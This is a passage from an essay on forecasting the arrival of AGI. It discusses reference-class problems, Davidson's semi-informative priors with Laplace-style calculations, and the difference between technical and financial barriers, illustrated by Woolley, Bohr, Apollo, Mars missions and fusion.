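This is the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every leading account of probability faces some version of it, not just those that define probability as a frequency. On his view, the insurer can properly speak of the woman's chance of survival given that she smokes, or given that she runs. The problem arises when someone wants a single number for her and has to decide which facts to take into account.

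The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The insurer would therefore look for smokers who run marathons, but might find only six. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. With AGI, the class soon contains only AGI itself, whose outcome isn't known yet.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who predicts many individual outcomes at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its predictions hold up among smokers and among runners, and adjust them. A forecaster of AGI can't do this because there is only one outcome to predict.

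### The classes proposed for AGI

Yudkowsky and Ord compare AGI with technologies that experts called impossible or remote. The base rate for this class is unknown because nobody has counted the doubted technologies that never arrived. If the class includes only technologies that experts called impossible, AGI may not belong in it, since few researchers in the Cybernews poll called AGI impossible.

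Sceptics often compare forecasts of near-term AGI with earlier predictions of AI breakthroughs, such as Herbert Simon's that machines would do any human work by 1985. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a commenter, taw, who went further and put belief in a technological singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which taw alleged had a success rate of 0%.

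These are classes of predictions rather than technologies, so they mainly show how reliable an announcement is. Unreliable announcements are no reason to lower one's probability of AGI, unless people make them more often when AGI is far away. The 0% also depends on which beliefs are included. For example, someone in 1780 who expected machines to transform how nearly everyone lived would have been right.

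A third comparison is with large goals that a research field has set itself. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields achieved, in a median time of 75 years. AI research was 70 years old in 2026, so AGI by the mid-2030s would not be unusually early by this standard. But the list includes only successes, and Davidson adjusts for that. He estimates that a field like AI has a 25% chance of success within its first 100 years on a conservative reading, and a 50% chance within its first 50 on an optimistic one. He considers this reference class the most relevant of the four he uses.

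Other forecasters look at changes as large as the industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson counts perhaps four times when growth became much faster, first with the evolution of brains and then with hunting, farming and industry. These transitions were rare and came with little warning. Hanson suggested in a 1998 abstract, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, that historical trends might bring another in about a century and a half, though he later considered the possibility of one by the middle of this century.

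Both sides can use this class, because such changes have happened, but so rarely that one is unlikely in any given decade. The rate also depends on how one counts. Davidson assumes that there have been two. Spread evenly over the roughly ten thousand years since farming began, they give an annual chance of about 1 in 5,000. But because technology now changes much faster than it did in ancient times, he spreads them over technological progress instead of years, which raises his upper limit for AGI to about 1 in 130.

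Davidson also uses two less familiar classes. One is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that about 1 in 170 of the open ones are solved in a given year. He thinks this class has the best data but is the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The other class is the transformative technologies that various fields are trying to build now. Assigning a high probability to every one of them would imply an absurd number of revolutions per decade, which limits the probability that can reasonably be assigned to AGI with this method.

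### When any analogy counts as an outside view

Some of these comparisons barely count as statistics. Hanson's class has only four members, one of which is the evolution of brains. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that “outside view” used to mean forecasting from a reference class but now covers almost any reasoning that avoids the details of the case. His list includes extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and finding an idea too weird to believe. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class at all. The other uses benefit from the reputation that reference-class forecasting earned on problems like Kahneman's.

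Kokotajlo also quotes a claim that people must use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. He recommends dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the actual method.

One reader replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reader's own judgement. Another found the two terms useful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms, but agreed that "outside view" overstated the strength of Hanson's comparison. People can meet Kokotajlo's complaint and keep the words if they ask which class someone has in mind, how many cases it contains and how they turned out. The survey majority fails this test. "Most researchers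 doubt it" is an argument for deference, and would become a reference-class forecast only with a record of how often such majorities had been right.

Hanson defends the outside view by pointing out that people usually ignore it on the grounds that their own case is exceptional, as they did when they claimed that the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies. In the passage quoted in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he tells readers to expect the same excuse about the next great change in growth, and to keep "a wary open mind". This is good advice when there is one obvious class. Kahneman's colleagues could have listed many ways in which their team was special, and their project would still have taken eight years.

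The post's author replies that in cases like this people search selectively for a class that supports their view, and calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". Taw and Hanson both appealed to the outside view but made quite different predictions. The author also asks why Hanson seems to apply the trend towards more peaceful contact between advanced societies to AIs but not to aliens. When two classes lead to different predictions, at least one side has to explain why the other's class doesn't apply. Hanson is right to be suspicious of such explanations, but choosing between the classes requires one.

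### Seventy years without success

AGI has never arrived, so its observed rate is zero. This can't be the right forecast, since everything that eventually succeeds has a rate of zero until it first does. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the opposite case, in which someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of three days. The observed rate is 100%, but three days don't justify certainty about the fourth. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, so the chance of a fourth sunrise is 4/5.

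Davidson's method generalises this rule by allowing more imaginary failures. If a sensible person would have given AGI a 1/*k* chance of arriving in the first year of research, that is equivalent to starting with *k* imaginary observations, one of which is a success. After *n* years of research without AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*k* + *n*).

To find the chance over several years, multiply the chances of failing in each. The next year fails with probability (*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n*), and the one after that with probability (*k* + *n*)/(*k* + *n* + 1). The numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the one before. After *m* years this leaves a probability of (*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1) that every year fails. The chance of success within *m* years is therefore

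*m* / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The usual starting date for AI research is a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so *n* is 70. Laplace's rule sets *k* at 2, which gives a 12.3% chance (10/81) of AGI in the next ten years. With *k* at 300, Davidson's central choice, the chance is 2.6% (10/379).

Laplace's value is far too optimistic. It implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years. The 91% also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. It falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. A *k* of 300 implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years, which someone might at least have believed in 1956.

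Davidson uses his reference classes to choose *k*. The table puts his values into the formula, with 70 failed years and 10 to come.

| Reference class | Davidson's first-year chance | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a research field, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Ambitious goals of a research field, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious goals of a research field, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
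| Other transformative technologies that fields are now trying to build, upper limit | 1/100 | 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |

Under the formula, researchers' long failure to build AGI counts mainly against expectations of early success, so it is weaker evidence that AGI is far off than people sometimes suggest. With *k* at 2, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance from 1/2 to 1/72. With *k* at 300, they lower it only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would hardly be surprised by seventy years without it. For the chance of AGI in the next ten years to be below 1%, *k* has to exceed about 920, so a sceptic who gives that answer must have thought AGI extraordinarily difficult before anyone had tried to build it.

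A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's framework, objected that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on every later trial, and called the framework useless. The model does make 1956 the most likely year for AGI, which is odd. But one can choose *k* by asking how likely success seemed over the first fifty or hundred years, instead of judging 1956 alone. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about fifty years their annual chances were within a factor of about two of the simple model's. The later results are similar because none of the models includes information about how many steps remain.

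### Counting effort instead of years

The calculation treats 1957, when very few people worked on AI, the same as 2026. It could instead count each year of one researcher's work as a trial. Suppose researchers have done 100,000 years of work so far and will do three times as much in the next decade (both figures are invented). With *k* at 2, the chance of AGI within the decade is 300,000/400,001, or 75%.

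This figure is untrustworthy, because a *k* of 2 now means that the first researcher had an even chance of building AGI alone within a year. The rule would also have given a 99.9% chance of AGI within the first 1,000 researcher-years. Changing *k* to 300 barely helps (74.9%), because the even chance then comes at 299 researcher-years instead of 299 calendar years. If the even chance comes at a million researcher-years, also an invented figure, the answer falls to 21%. Davidson found a 71% chance of AGI by 2036 when he applied Laplace's starting assumption to researcher-years, and called the values in his table "not trustworthy" for the same reason.

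He prefers to count each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial, so that going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He then adjusts the first-trial chance so that a field growing at an ordinary rate gets the same forecast as before. He takes the ordinary rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort between 1930 and 2014. AI research has grown faster, by about 11% a year if the number of published papers is a fair guide, so each year of it counts as about two and a half ordinary years.

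On this method, the tripled effort in the example has a much smaller effect. Doing three times as much work as in all previous years combined would quadruple the total, which would take a field growing at 4.3% a year 33 years. The past seventy years of AI research, at 11% growth, count as about 174 years of 4.3% growth. With *k* at 300, the chance is 33/(300 + 174 + 33 − 1), or 6.5%. This is well above the 2.6% from counting calendar years but far below 75%.

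Davidson also tried counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Commenting on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Carl Shulman argued that forecasts based on inputs should use time, labour and computing power together, but give the most attention to computing power, because it has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the others. Vanessa Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour doesn't make labour unimportant, and asked whether a chatbot built like those of the 1960s could compete with GPT-3 however much computing power it had. Her example suggests that counting computing power alone is not enough. But Shulman had included labour, and he argued that much software progress consists of adapting to new hardware.

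Davidson published his own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 in March 2021.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column counts only failures since 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Davidson combined the three methods, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He acknowledged that he had set the weights by intuition. He also calculated that his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

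All these figures leave out how capable AI has become. The first formula would give the same answer today if no AI program had improved since 1970. Davidson deliberately excludes this evidence so that his result can serve as a starting point, though he recognises that some people think it is the most important evidence.

### Choosing classes before seeing their rates

A forecaster can avoid choosing a reference class because of the answer it gives by listing several classes before looking up any of their rates. The list should include at least one class that someone on the other side would pick. Someone inclined to doubt AGI might start with failed AI predictions and add goals that research fields have achieved. An enthusiast might start with the industrial revolution and add research goals that remain unmet after a century.

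For each class, the forecaster should write down what AGI has in common with its members and why that should affect when AGI arrives. "A large research field is trying to build it" is a good reason, because most technologies come from people trying to build them. "Its supporters sound like prophets" is a much weaker reason, because it concerns the supporters rather than the technology. Davidson then weights each class by its relevance. He didn't find a precise formula useful for this, and he thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

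The forecaster should report the whole range as well as any average. Davidson's classes put the chance of AGI in the next ten years between 0.3% and 7.8% when each trial is a calendar year. With a range this wide, someone who says 1% and someone who says 7% can't refute each other by citing "the base rate". But every figure in the range is below 10%, and the highest in the table of Davidson's own estimates for 2036 is 28%. So anyone who thinks AGI will probably arrive by then needs further evidence, such as how capable AI has become.

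An average can hide this. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model spread its probability over many poorly grounded sub-models, and that most readers would look only at the median. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single estimate. Governments can do this more easily when the forecaster has published the range.

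Davidson also proposed testing his method by listing the developments that people in 1920 thought would matter most in the twentieth century, applying the same calculation to each, and checking whether the resulting probabilities were well calibrated. The list would have to include the developments that never happened.

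## Separating technical from financial barriers

Someone who says that a technology won't arrive may mean that it faces a technical barrier, either because physics forbids it, like a perpetual-motion machine, or because nobody knows how to make it, like a pill that stops ageing. They may instead mean that it faces a financial barrier, either because it would cost too much, like a bridge across the Atlantic, or because nobody wants it enough to pay for it, like a town on the seabed.

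Scientists and engineers know most about technical barriers. They can also estimate what a project would cost, though often badly. But funding depends on wars, elections, rivals and customers, and a physicist may know no more about those than other well-read people. A layperson should therefore find out whether an expert's doubt is about technical or financial barriers before deferring to it.

### Woolley and Bohr

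After the astronomer Richard Woolley called space travel "utter bilge", he went on to talk about money. Reporters had asked him about interplanetary travel in January 1956, when he landed in London to take up the post of Astronomer Royal. Pharos (1956), a columnist in the *Spectator*, promptly proposed a medal for his answer, and people still mock him for giving it shortly before the first satellite. According to TIME's *Utter Bilge?*, Woolley doubted that anybody would "ever put up enough money" and asked what good it would do. Watson, in *Reaching for the Stars*, reports him adding that people would learn much more about the universe by spending the same amount on astronomical equipment.

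Later retellings changed Woolley's words, the date and even the speaker. Mike Dworetsky of University College London corrected one of them in a 2004 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that Woolley said going to the Moon would "cost as much as a major war". The other accounts word the remark differently, but in all of them Woolley is complaining about the cost. Dworetsky adds that Woolley knew perfectly well about the plans to launch small satellites.

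Thirteen years later, Americans landed on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 prices. Woolley was right that the trip would be extremely expensive but wrong that nobody would pay for it, at least for the Moon. Nobody has yet paid to send people to another planet. Dworetsky thinks Woolley's only failure of vision was to discount the possibility that a major power would spend so much on prestige, and being an astronomer gave Woolley no special ability to foresee that.

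Rocket engineers made the opposite mistake and underestimated the cost. Years before the Moon landing, TIME reported their claim that they needed only $4 billion and an all-out effort like the one that produced the atomic bomb to get there. They were right that a landing was possible, but it cost nearly five times as much, partly because of inflation. Some astronomers also had technical doubts. J. G. Porter accepted the general idea but thought the engineers had overlooked some basic difficulties.

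Niels Bohr's doubt about the atomic bomb also concerned scale. In early 1939 he told a group of physicists that only uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could make a bomb work. Teller, in *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, remembered him saying that they could not get enough of it "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory". SHIPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939* gives the wording as "one huge factory", which it takes from a 1986 history by Richard Rhodes.

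The exact words are uncertain, because Edward Teller was recalling them in 1996 and placed the meeting at Stanford, although it seems to have taken place in Eugene Wigner's office at Princeton. There is better evidence for the substance. In a 1964 talk reproduced in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, recalled that uranium-235 was "formidably hard to separate", and that Bohr therefore did not expect a bomb soon.

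The American government built the factories. It first estimated that the Manhattan Project would cost about $148 million, but the Congressional Research Service gives a final cost of $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. In its most expensive year the project took 0.4% of the country's economic output, a huge amount for one weapon but far short of the whole country's output. Science Musings (1996) relates that when Bohr reached Los Alamos and Teller began to remind him of his scepticism, Bohr repeated the remark about the factory and said, "You have done just that."

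Like Woolley, Bohr had identified a real obstacle and misjudged what a government would pay to overcome it. But the two kinds of barrier were connected, because the size of the factory depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which nobody knew in 1939. Reed's collection of quotations from the project's documents includes a March 1942 letter in which Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that the necessary amount now appeared to be smaller. This technical finding reduced the financial barrier. Reed also quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè, who thought that all the planning "would have come to naught" if a few measurements of how readily nuclei react had differed by a factor of two, a problem that money would not have solved.

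### Marvels that nobody paid for

Scott Alexander made a more general argument in his 2014 Slate Star Codex essay *Promising The Moon*. He complains that people imagine something impressive, predict that fifty years of hard work will produce it, and look for someone to blame when it doesn't appear, although hardly anyone has worked on it. His examples include lunar colonies, undersea domes and ten-mile-high buildings. He thinks technology mostly advances through steps that are each useful and profitable, unless a government or tycoon pays for something else. Antarctica is much easier to live in than space, and nobody has colonised it either. He accepts that governments can sometimes support a technology through an unprofitable stage, as they did by subsidising solar power.

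If Alexander is right, these failures don't belong in a reference class for AGI, which rich companies are trying hard to build. A sceptic who counts the lack of moon bases as a failed technology forecast will get a base rate of success that is too low for well-funded projects. But Alexander argues by example and doesn't count how many failed forecasts fit his description. The commenter Alyssa Vance objected that hardly anyone had seriously expected ten-mile-high buildings by 2014. She thought serious plans that were later cancelled, such as nuclear power for everybody, would be a better test.

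Even Alexander's examples show how hard it is to guess what people will buy. He ridiculed futurists for predicting that people would control their lights by phone, but shops now sell such lights as ordinary household goods.

Crewed missions to Mars provide a fairer test, because a sceptic made a bet about them in advance. In *Space Travel Troubles*, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson describes a friendly bet he made in 1998 with Louis Friedman, then head of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration. Tyson bet that before 2005 there would be "no funded plan in place by any government" to send people to Mars. He based this on history rather than physics. The very expensive projects he had studied all served to glorify a person or god, to make money, or to gain an advantage in war. The United States funded Apollo because it was competing with the Soviet Union, and Tyson saw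 no similar reason to go to Mars.

In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that NASA would return people to the Moon by 2020 and, in the words of the Congressional Research Service, "someday" send them to Mars. AIP (2004) reported an official costing of the plan up to 2020, which included crewed missions to the Moon but only robotic ones to Mars. Sending people to Mars had no date or budget, so it wasn't a funded plan, and on the American evidence Tyson won. The Obama administration dropped even the Moon goal in 2010, as The Space Review recounts.

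There is still no such plan. The Planetary Society's *Ignition* (2026) reports that NASA expects to spend about $20 billion on a lunar base over seven years, while the Mars projects it announced are robotic. *Trump Sets Sights on Mars as the Next Major U.S. Space Goal* (Vargas, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in August directed NASA to explore commercial ways of sending people to Mars, which falls well short of funding a mission.

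Tyson quotes a colleague's joke that Mars is getting farther away. In 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun planned to land people there by 1982, thirteen years later. In 1989 the first President Bush promised a landing by 2019, thirty years later. Dates can slip like this just because nobody pays for the work, so we can't tell from missed dates alone whether the barrier was technical or financial. The same applies to human-level AI, whose predicted dates also moved later for decades, though people often take this to show that researchers lacked some essential idea.

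Financial barriers can also fall without an increase in funding if costs drop. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Interest in space science and space travel*, called Apollo a dead end because it was too expensive to sustain, but he expected improving technology to make space travel cheap. Similarly, Tyson said he would lose his bet only if missions became considerably cheaper.

Supersonic airliners failed financially after engineers had solved the technical problem. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it. The United States had abandoned its own supersonic airliner in 1971, when Congress stopped funding it. No airline flies a supersonic aircraft today. An engineer who said in 1965 that such aircraft could carry passengers would have been right, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that most long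 flights would soon be supersonic, because that also depended on fares, fuel and how much noise people on the ground would tolerate.

It is harder to tell whether the barriers to fusion power are technical or financial. Do the Math's *Futuristic Physicists?* describes an informal survey of physicists at several leading American universities. The median professor thought it likely that people would power society with fusion within 500 years, and few expected this within 50. Only 8% thought it unlikely ever to happen. Physicists are well placed to judge whether fusion power is physically possible, but the date also depends on what governments and companies will spend over many decades, and respondents gave a single answer that combined both judgements. The question also specified fusion with deuterium alone, which is harder than the deuterium and tritium reaction that most projects pursue,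 so respondents may have given later dates than they would have for fusion in general.

Supporters often say that fusion is late because governments spent too little on it. They may be right, but anyone whose forecast has failed can make the same excuse. The excuse is more convincing if the forecasters said beforehand what a given sum would achieve and then didn't receive the money. The rocket engineers had named a price and a result, so their claim could be tested by Apollo.

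Fusion also faces a technical barrier. In 2022 a fuel pellet at an American laboratory released more energy than the lasers delivered to it, but the equipment drew roughly a hundred times as much from the grid as the pellet released. Rutherford calculated a similar shortfall for his proton beam. Someone still has to find an affordable way to close the gap for fusion.

Large research budgets can also produce disappointing results. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 prices) on energy research over 35 years, more than it had spent on Apollo. The Congressional Research Service notes that this effort is generally considered less successful than Apollo or the Manhattan Project. One reason may be that its annual spending never exceeded 0.1% of national output, whereas the other two each reached 0.4%. Another difference is that the government wanted the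 atomic bomb and the Moon landing for itself and was willing to pay whatever they cost, while new energy technologies had to be worth their price to private buyers.

### Forecasts about clean energy

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same forecasters who underestimated AI were too optimistic about two clean-energy technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Direct air capture removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

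Both technologies already worked in 2022, when the forecasters made these predictions. For the forecasts to come true, producers had to cut costs and find customers, but nobody had to discover a new principle. The domain experts did worse than the superforecasters on both questions, though they had done better on AI benchmarks. This fits the idea that knowing how a technology works is little help in predicting how much of it people will buy. But there were only two questions, and another possible explanation is that people who specialise in climate technology tend to be hopeful about it.

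Financial forecasts don't always err towards optimism. The AI Digest respondents, for example, greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

### Two ways to reach 6%

When an expert gives a technology a low probability of arriving by some date, it helps to split the figure into two factors. Let *m* be the chance that researchers find a workable method by then, and *p* the chance that, if they do, someone pays to build the technology in time. The probability of arrival is then *m* × *p*. Two experts can both say 6% even if one mainly doubts that researchers will find a method and the other mainly doubts that anyone will pay to build the technology.

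| Illustrative figures | Expert who doubts the method | Expert who doubts the money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a method (*m*) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance that someone pays, given a method (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance of arrival | 6% | 6% |
| After large new funding | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| After someone demonstrates a method | 1 × 0.6 = 60% | 1 × 0.1 = 10% |

Suppose a government or an industry commits a very large sum, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 for the first expert and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second. The first expert's forecast should then rise to 9% and the second's to 30%. If the money pays only for construction, the first expert's forecast can never exceed 10%, however much anyone spends. A laboratory breakthrough would change the first expert's forecast more, raising it to 60% and the second's to only 10%.

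A layperson who knows only that both experts said 6% can't tell how to respond to either piece of news. If the experts gave their figures before the money arrived, still relying on 6% may be a large mistake, even though neither expert was wrong about the technology. Bohr's doubt was financial. Once the government had decided to pay for the factories, his remark gave much less reason to think that a bomb was far away.

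The second factor has to be the chance of payment given that a method exists. In 1939, few people would have bet that the United States would soon spend $2 billion on uranium. They would have given much better odds if told that physicists would find a workable design during a world war. Multiplying *m* by the overall chance of payment usually gives too low an answer, because a working method attracts money.

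### What money can do for AI

AGI sceptics disagree about whether the barrier is technical or financial. LeCun and Marcus think that current methods lack something essential, while others expect computing costs to become unaffordable. It has become hard to argue that nobody will pay for the attempt, because the leading AI companies already have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, and the largest technology companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

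In an American economy of about $30 trillion, a project that took the same 0.4% share as the Manhattan Project and Apollo would cost $120 billion a year, and spending on AI data centres has already passed that level. The comparison somewhat overstates spending on AI research, because many of those data centres serve existing customers. Unlike the governments that paid for the bomb and the Moon landing, the data centres' owners also expect to earn their money back, and they could cut spending if revenue disappoints. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for the bomb, Apollo and energy research each rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Today's budgets therefore make a high *p* reasonable for the next few years, but less reasonable for the next twenty.

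Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Spending can't keep growing very fast indefinitely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the largest training run costs $1 billion this year and the cost triples every year. It would reach $243 billion after five years and about $2.2 trillion, or 7% of the American economy, after seven. Growth would have to slow before then, even if investors remained enthusiastic.

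Progress could continue after spending levelled off, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same computing power. Suppose that efficiency triples every year, in line with Alexander's figure of about 200% growth. Effective computing power would then grow ninefold a year if spending also tripled, and threefold if spending stayed flat. Flat spending would therefore halve the pace of progress, from about three doublings a year to about one and a half. The slowdown would be larger if researchers needed ever bigger experiments to find the efficiency improvements.

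Shortages of chips and electricity are neither purely technical nor purely financial barriers. A company can offer twice as much for either, but a power station, a grid connection or a chip factory takes years to build, so in the short run much of the extra money just raises the price. These shortages can hold up a project that its backers are willing to pay for. They therefore matter a good deal to a forecast for 2029, but much less to one for 2045, since suppliers would have had time to expand. Someone who cites these shortages as a reason to doubt that AGI is near needs a different argument to show that it is decades away.

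Some survey definitions include the cost of running an AI system, which is separate from the cost of developing it. AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human workers. Suppose a system can do everything an analyst does, and the analyst costs $200 a day. If the system costs $300 a day to run, it meets the institute's cost condition but not AI Impacts'. If the same system costs $1,200 a day, it meets neither.

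A researcher who expects machines to match people in 2035, but to cost more until 2042, should therefore answer 2042 in the AI Impacts survey. The survey's instruction to ignore adoption doesn't remove this condition on cost. Some of the scepticism in these surveys may be about price, so a reader who mainly wants to know when AI could become dangerous should allow for an earlier date. A system too expensive to replace an office worker might still be worth running to design a weapon or do AI research.

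The most important question for AI is whether spending can also raise *m*, the chance of finding a method. Those who think scale has produced the main advances point out that language models improved for years largely because companies trained bigger models on more data. If this continues, researchers already have most of the method, and AGI resembles the case in the right-hand column of the table, where money makes a large difference. The three-quarters of respondents in the 2025 survey who doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI would put it nearer the left-hand column. They can accept that scale produced the earlier advances and still think it won't supply whatever is missing.

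The Manhattan Project shows that money can sometimes help people find a missing idea. Its leaders paid for both uranium and plutonium because they didn't know which they could produce. In 1944 physicists discovered that plutonium released stray neutrons too readily for the design they had planned. In Reed's collection, John Manley recalls that they would have had to write off their whole investment in plutonium unless somebody found another way to assemble the bomb. David Hawkins, who wrote an early history of Los Alamos, says that no experimental result at the time gave good reason to believe a plutonium bomb was possible. The laboratory successfully tested one in July 1945. It had the people and material to try a very difficult alternative, and it could fall back on uranium if that failed.

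But the physicists at Los Alamos knew exactly which problem they had to solve, whereas AI researchers disagree about what is missing from current systems, or whether anything is. Money is less useful when nobody knows what to spend it on, although it can still pay for many different attempts. In the left-hand column of the table, new funding that only pays for construction raises the chance of arrival to 9%. If the funding also doubles the chance of finding a method, from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of arrival is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%.

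## Testing an argument that AGI is near or far

Whether more money would bring AGI quickly depends on how much of the method researchers already have, which only an inside-view argument can address. Most people can't check the technical steps of such an argument, but they can test it with several questions that need little technical knowledge. They can use the answers to judge how much the argument should change their view, though a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

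### Naming a cause and ruling something out

A useful argument includes a cause that would make AGI arrive early or late. For example, someone might say that AI now does part of the work of AI research, so each generation of systems helps to build the next one faster. A sceptic might say that language models stop learning when their training ends, so they can't learn a job by doing it. People can check either claim and notice if it stops being true. "AI has improved every year" and "people have been wrong about AGI for seventy years" don't include a cause. They describe patterns without indicating when those patterns might end.

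The argument should also rule something out in the near future. Yudkowsky checked for this by asking the conference panel to name the least impressive feat that nobody could achieve within two years. He reasoned that anyone who knows what will still be impossible after ten more years of research should easily be able to name something that will be impossible after two. "Building AGI" would be a legitimate answer but not a helpful one, because a more modest feat gives more information about where the speaker thinks the obstacles are.

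One of the panel's two answers was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns people interpret by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" means the trophy. The best programs then scored 50–60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90% within two years. That seems to have been correct, but programs passed 90% in 2019, soon after the two years were up. So a sceptic can pass Yudkowsky's test and still be wrong to think that an obstacle will last for decades.

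People who expect AGI soon should likewise name something AI will be doing in two years, so that if AI isn't doing it by then, that counts against their view. "Progress will continue" is too weak a prediction to test, because some benchmark score will always be rising.

### Better tools and other routes

A sceptic who lists the failures of this year's systems needs a reason to expect the same failures in later ones. For example, sceptics cited METR's trial, in which AI tools added 19% to the time experienced software developers took to complete tasks. The trial was good evidence about the tools of early 2025 but is weak evidence about those of 2030.

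Enthusiasts make a similar mistake when they assume that AI will improve equally at everything. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. The argument that the tools will get better is therefore stronger for programming than for running a laboratory.

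The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology needs only one route to succeed, so anyone who predicts failure has to rule out all of them. Pessimists often consider only one route, find a step in it that looks hopeless, and conclude that the technology will fail. A critic of the Wright brothers could have said correctly that their methods would never reproduce a bird's flight, but people also learned to fly with jets, rockets and helicopters. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they built computers from transistors instead.

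The chance of getting AGI by a given date can depend heavily on how many approaches there are to each advance it needs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AGI needs four advances, and each has only one approach, with a 50% chance of working by 2036. The chance of getting all four is then 6%. If each advance instead has three independent approaches, each with a 50% chance, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%, and the chance of getting all four advances rises to 59%. But if one of the four has only a single approach, with a 10% chance, the chance of getting all four falls to 7%, and adding approaches to the other three could not raise it above 10%.

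Gwern accepts that an argument based on a single step is valid if physics forbids the goal or if every way of doing that step is very hard. A sceptic about AGI should therefore identify such a step. The sceptic can also question whether the approaches to AGI are independent, since several ways of training similar neural networks might all fail for the same reason. Having many routes also doesn't guarantee an early date. Fusion researchers have tried several different reactor designs, and nobody has a fusion power station yet.

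Forecasts of early AGI can also depend on a chain of steps. AGI by 2029 might require that spending keeps growing, that progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work, and that AI speeds up research without hitting a bottleneck. If each has an independent 70% chance, the chance of all three is 34%. Other routes to AGI raise the chance less for such an early date, because little time would remain to try a second route if the first failed.

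### Checking the author's record

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, reviewed some of Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably in about 2008 or 2010.

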